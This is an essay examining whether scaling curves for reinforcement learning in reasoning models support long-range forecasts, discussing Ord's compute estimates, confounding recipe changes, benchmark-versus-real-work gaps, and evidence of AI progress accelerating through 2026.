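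Ord's 10,000-fold rule is very sensitive to the slope. If accuracy rises by s percentage points for each factor of ten in compute, going from 20% to 80% multiplies compute by

$$10^{60/s}$$

A slope of 15 gives 10,000, and a slope of 30 gives 100. Cheng and colleagues fitted straight lines with slopes of 13 for mathematics alone and 22 with coding problems, which would give about 40,000 and 550. These are local slopes from one small model, so they don't provide a better estimate for OpenAI's systems, but they show that a modest change in the training problems can change the result by a factor of more than 70.

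Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects to Ord on similar grounds. It points out that the data are thin and that OpenAI removed the numbers from the original compute axis. It also notes that ScaleRL's slope is more than twice GRPO's in Khatri and colleagues' comparison, though at far lower compute than o1 or o3. In Ord's comparison, doubling the slope would make reinforcement learning about as efficient as inference and reduce the millionfold estimate to a thousandfold.

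Ord responds to the worry about relying on one company by arguing that other leading companies' models are about as good as OpenAI's, so none of them can be scaling notably better. This is weak evidence about the slopes of their scaling curves, because two companies can reach the same score with different base models, training data and amounts of compute.

The millionfold estimate also assumes that a company scales reinforcement learning alone. Shen and colleagues found in their chess experiments that more pretraining makes later reinforcement learning more productive. They used their fitted law to calculate the best split of compute between the two for budgets up to 10²¹ operations, about ten times beyond their runs. The best share for reinforcement learning rose only from about 20% for a 50-million-parameter model to 28% for one with 680 million. If larger language models behave similarly,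 a company would expand pretraining almost as fast as reinforcement learning, and the millionfold case would never arise. This objection doesn't affect Ord's narrower claim that further increases are expensive once reinforcement learning is a large part of the training budget.

### One line through several models

OpenAI's chart from o1 to o3 combines results from two models, and outsiders don't know how much their recipes and base models differed. Ord extends the comparison to GPT-5, noting that o3 needs about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5 on two benchmarks. That fits the rule if GPT-5 had ten times as much reinforcement learning as o3, but Ord had no compute figures to confirm that it did.

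Better recipes and base models make a line through successive releases steeper than compute alone would. For example, Interconnects reports that the larger model Khatri and colleagues trained beat their 8-billion-parameter model with one sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. On a chart of releases, switching from the smaller model to the larger one would look like an unusually large gain from training.

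Fine-tuning before reinforcement learning can have an even larger effect. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 used about 6 × 10²³ operations for reinforcement learning, Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra about 10²³, and Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning less than 10²⁰. Llama-Nemotron's benchmark scores were comparable to R1's, and Phi-4-reasoning also did well with less than 1/6,000 of R1's reinforcement learning compute. The Nvidia and Microsoft models had both first been fine-tuned on reasoning written by stronger models, so much of their ability came from compute that the horizontal axis leaves out.

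Comparing a reasoning model with its predecessor doesn't reliably isolate the effect of reinforcement learning either. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* compares pairs such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but warns that the newer model may differ in more than its reasoning training.

The effect of a slowdown in compute growth depends on how much of past progress came from compute and how much from better recipes. Suppose successive releases gain 15 points for every tenfold increase in compute, with 10 points coming from compute and 5 from better recipes. If compute grows a thousandfold a year, the yearly gain is 45 points, of which 30 come from compute and 15 from recipes. When compute growth slows to fourfold a year, a forecaster who attributes the whole past gain to compute predicts 9 points. If recipes keep improving at the old yearly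 rate, the gain is 21. The gain could be lower if better recipes depend on experiments that also become more expensive. Epoch AI says the cost of such experiments could stop reasoning models from scaling as far as expected.

A ceiling fitted to an old recipe can cause the opposite error, a forecast that is too low, because a better recipe may exceed that ceiling. For example, the final recipe of Khatri and colleagues exceeded the ceiling fitted to their starting recipe.

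### Held-out problems, benchmarks and real work

The smoothest curves usually come from testing on problems that resemble the training data. Held-out problems of this kind, like those of Khatri and colleagues, are useful for comparing recipes but predict performance on other tasks poorly. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, training on mathematics raised Qwen's MATH500 score from 75.5% to 87.4% but lowered its tool-use score from 30.9% to 22.7%. The same training data raised a Gemma model's tool-use score from 43.3% to 52.6%. A forecast of tool use based on held-out mathematics problems would wrongly predict an improvement for Qwen.

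Meta cites the rising share of training problems solved within 16 attempts as a sign that its model's reasoning stays diverse, but 16 attempts may be too few to tell. On AIME 2024, Cheng's mathematics training raised the share solved within 16 attempts from 51% to 67%, but the share solved within 1,024 attempts fell from 90% to 83%. That fall could be chance, because it amounts to only two of 30 problems, one of which the base model had solved three times and the other once. On 377 coding problems, the run with coding data also gained at 16 attempts and lost slightly at 1,024.

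The general record of AI progress has the same bias. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, three of the four measures accelerated, and those three lean heavily towards programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. The fourth, WeirdML V2, shows no clear acceleration, though it has only about a year of scores from before reasoning models. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

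Performance on real work may lag further behind. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based estimates of how long a task AI can complete with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Part of the gap may arise because the two kinds of figure come from different mixes of tasks, but a smooth benchmark curve still can't be used as a forecast of useful work. In Patel's *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026), the researcher Beren Millidge describes a future in which models master every benchmark and training environment but still perform less well in real use. Millidge considers this unlikely because reinforcement learning already generalises to some extent.

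### What a stable recipe can and can't predict

The best argument for extrapolation is that a company can hold its own recipe fixed. Interconnects describes fitting a curve to the first quarter of a run's compute and predicting the rest, and the long run by Khatri and colleagues shows that this can work when training stays stable. A company that knows its base model, data and past failures can use such curves to choose which of two recipes to use for a much larger run. Interconnects describes this as their main use and questions whether they reveal anything as fundamental as pretraining laws do.

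Predicting the rest of a run from its first quarter means extrapolating the curve by a factor of four. Ord's comparison extrapolates it by a factor of a million, and a company would almost certainly change its recipe over that range. Evidence that runs are predictable therefore gives little support to long-range forecasts, whether optimistic or pessimistic.

Outsiders also lack the information to update a forecast when the recipe changes. According to Interconnects, the tricks that work for a particular model and dataset are a well-kept secret. Even evaluators with access to a company may be unable to publish what they learn. Anthropic removed from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) most of the evidence that METR, an AI evaluation organisation, had found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help other developers move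 faster.

The public studies are still relevant to frontier systems whose training recipes are secret. If changes in batch size, answer length and numerical precision can shift a small model's scaling curve, they can probably shift a frontier system's too, though the size of each shift may be quite different.

### The forecasts by late 2026

The earliest forecast from these curves was broadly right about direction. In *The promise of reasoning models*, Epoch AI noted that DeepSeek had spent only about $1 million on R1's reinforcement learning, and expected much better results soon as companies spent more. Some people thought this could make AI progress exceptionally fast in 2025. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalls having considered it plausible that by August models would complete eight-hour programming tasks half the time. Models fell short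 of that, and progress sped up without any very large jump. The length of task they could complete was doubling about every 135 days, compared with 210 days historically.

Epoch AI's suggestion of a slowdown within about a year looks less plausible. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the uncertainty range at roughly 1.3 to 3 times and reports that METR saw no strong diminishing returns. Later that month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reached a similar conclusion about public models and added that the improvement was getting harder to measure.

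The old slopes may still have been right. Growth in reinforcement-learning compute may well have slowed as Epoch AI expected, while better recipes, base models and inference compensated. Epoch AI allowed for this in 2025, when it noted that most of the early progress might have come from better data or algorithms. METR attributes most of the recent acceleration to AI helping with research, which would make recipes improve faster.

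Ord's expectation that future gains would depend on models using more tokens per answer has held up better. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) attributes much of the speed-up to long chains of reasoning learned through reinforcement learning. Tillman adds that some newer models keep improving with far more inference compute than they ever used on a task in training. But Ord also suggested that companies might be losing the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence, and the pace of progress in 2026 shows little sign of that.

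The cause of the acceleration is still disputed. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist argued in November 2026 that Anthropic's speed-up resembles one at OpenAI a year earlier. On an index that combines many benchmarks, each company's rate of progress roughly doubled once, OpenAI's in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. Adopting large-scale reinforcement learning, which a company does only once, could explain both. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, lists other explanations for a jump at Anthropic, including an unusually large increase in training compute. Its Mythos model costs about five times as much to use, which suggests a model about five times larger.

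These explanations lead to different forecasts, but the trend in release scores is consistent with all of them. A company could distinguish between them by training an old and a new base model, each with an old and a new recipe, at two levels of reinforcement-learning compute. That takes eight runs, none of which would need to be as large as the training run for a released model. No company seems to have published such a comparison for a frontier model.
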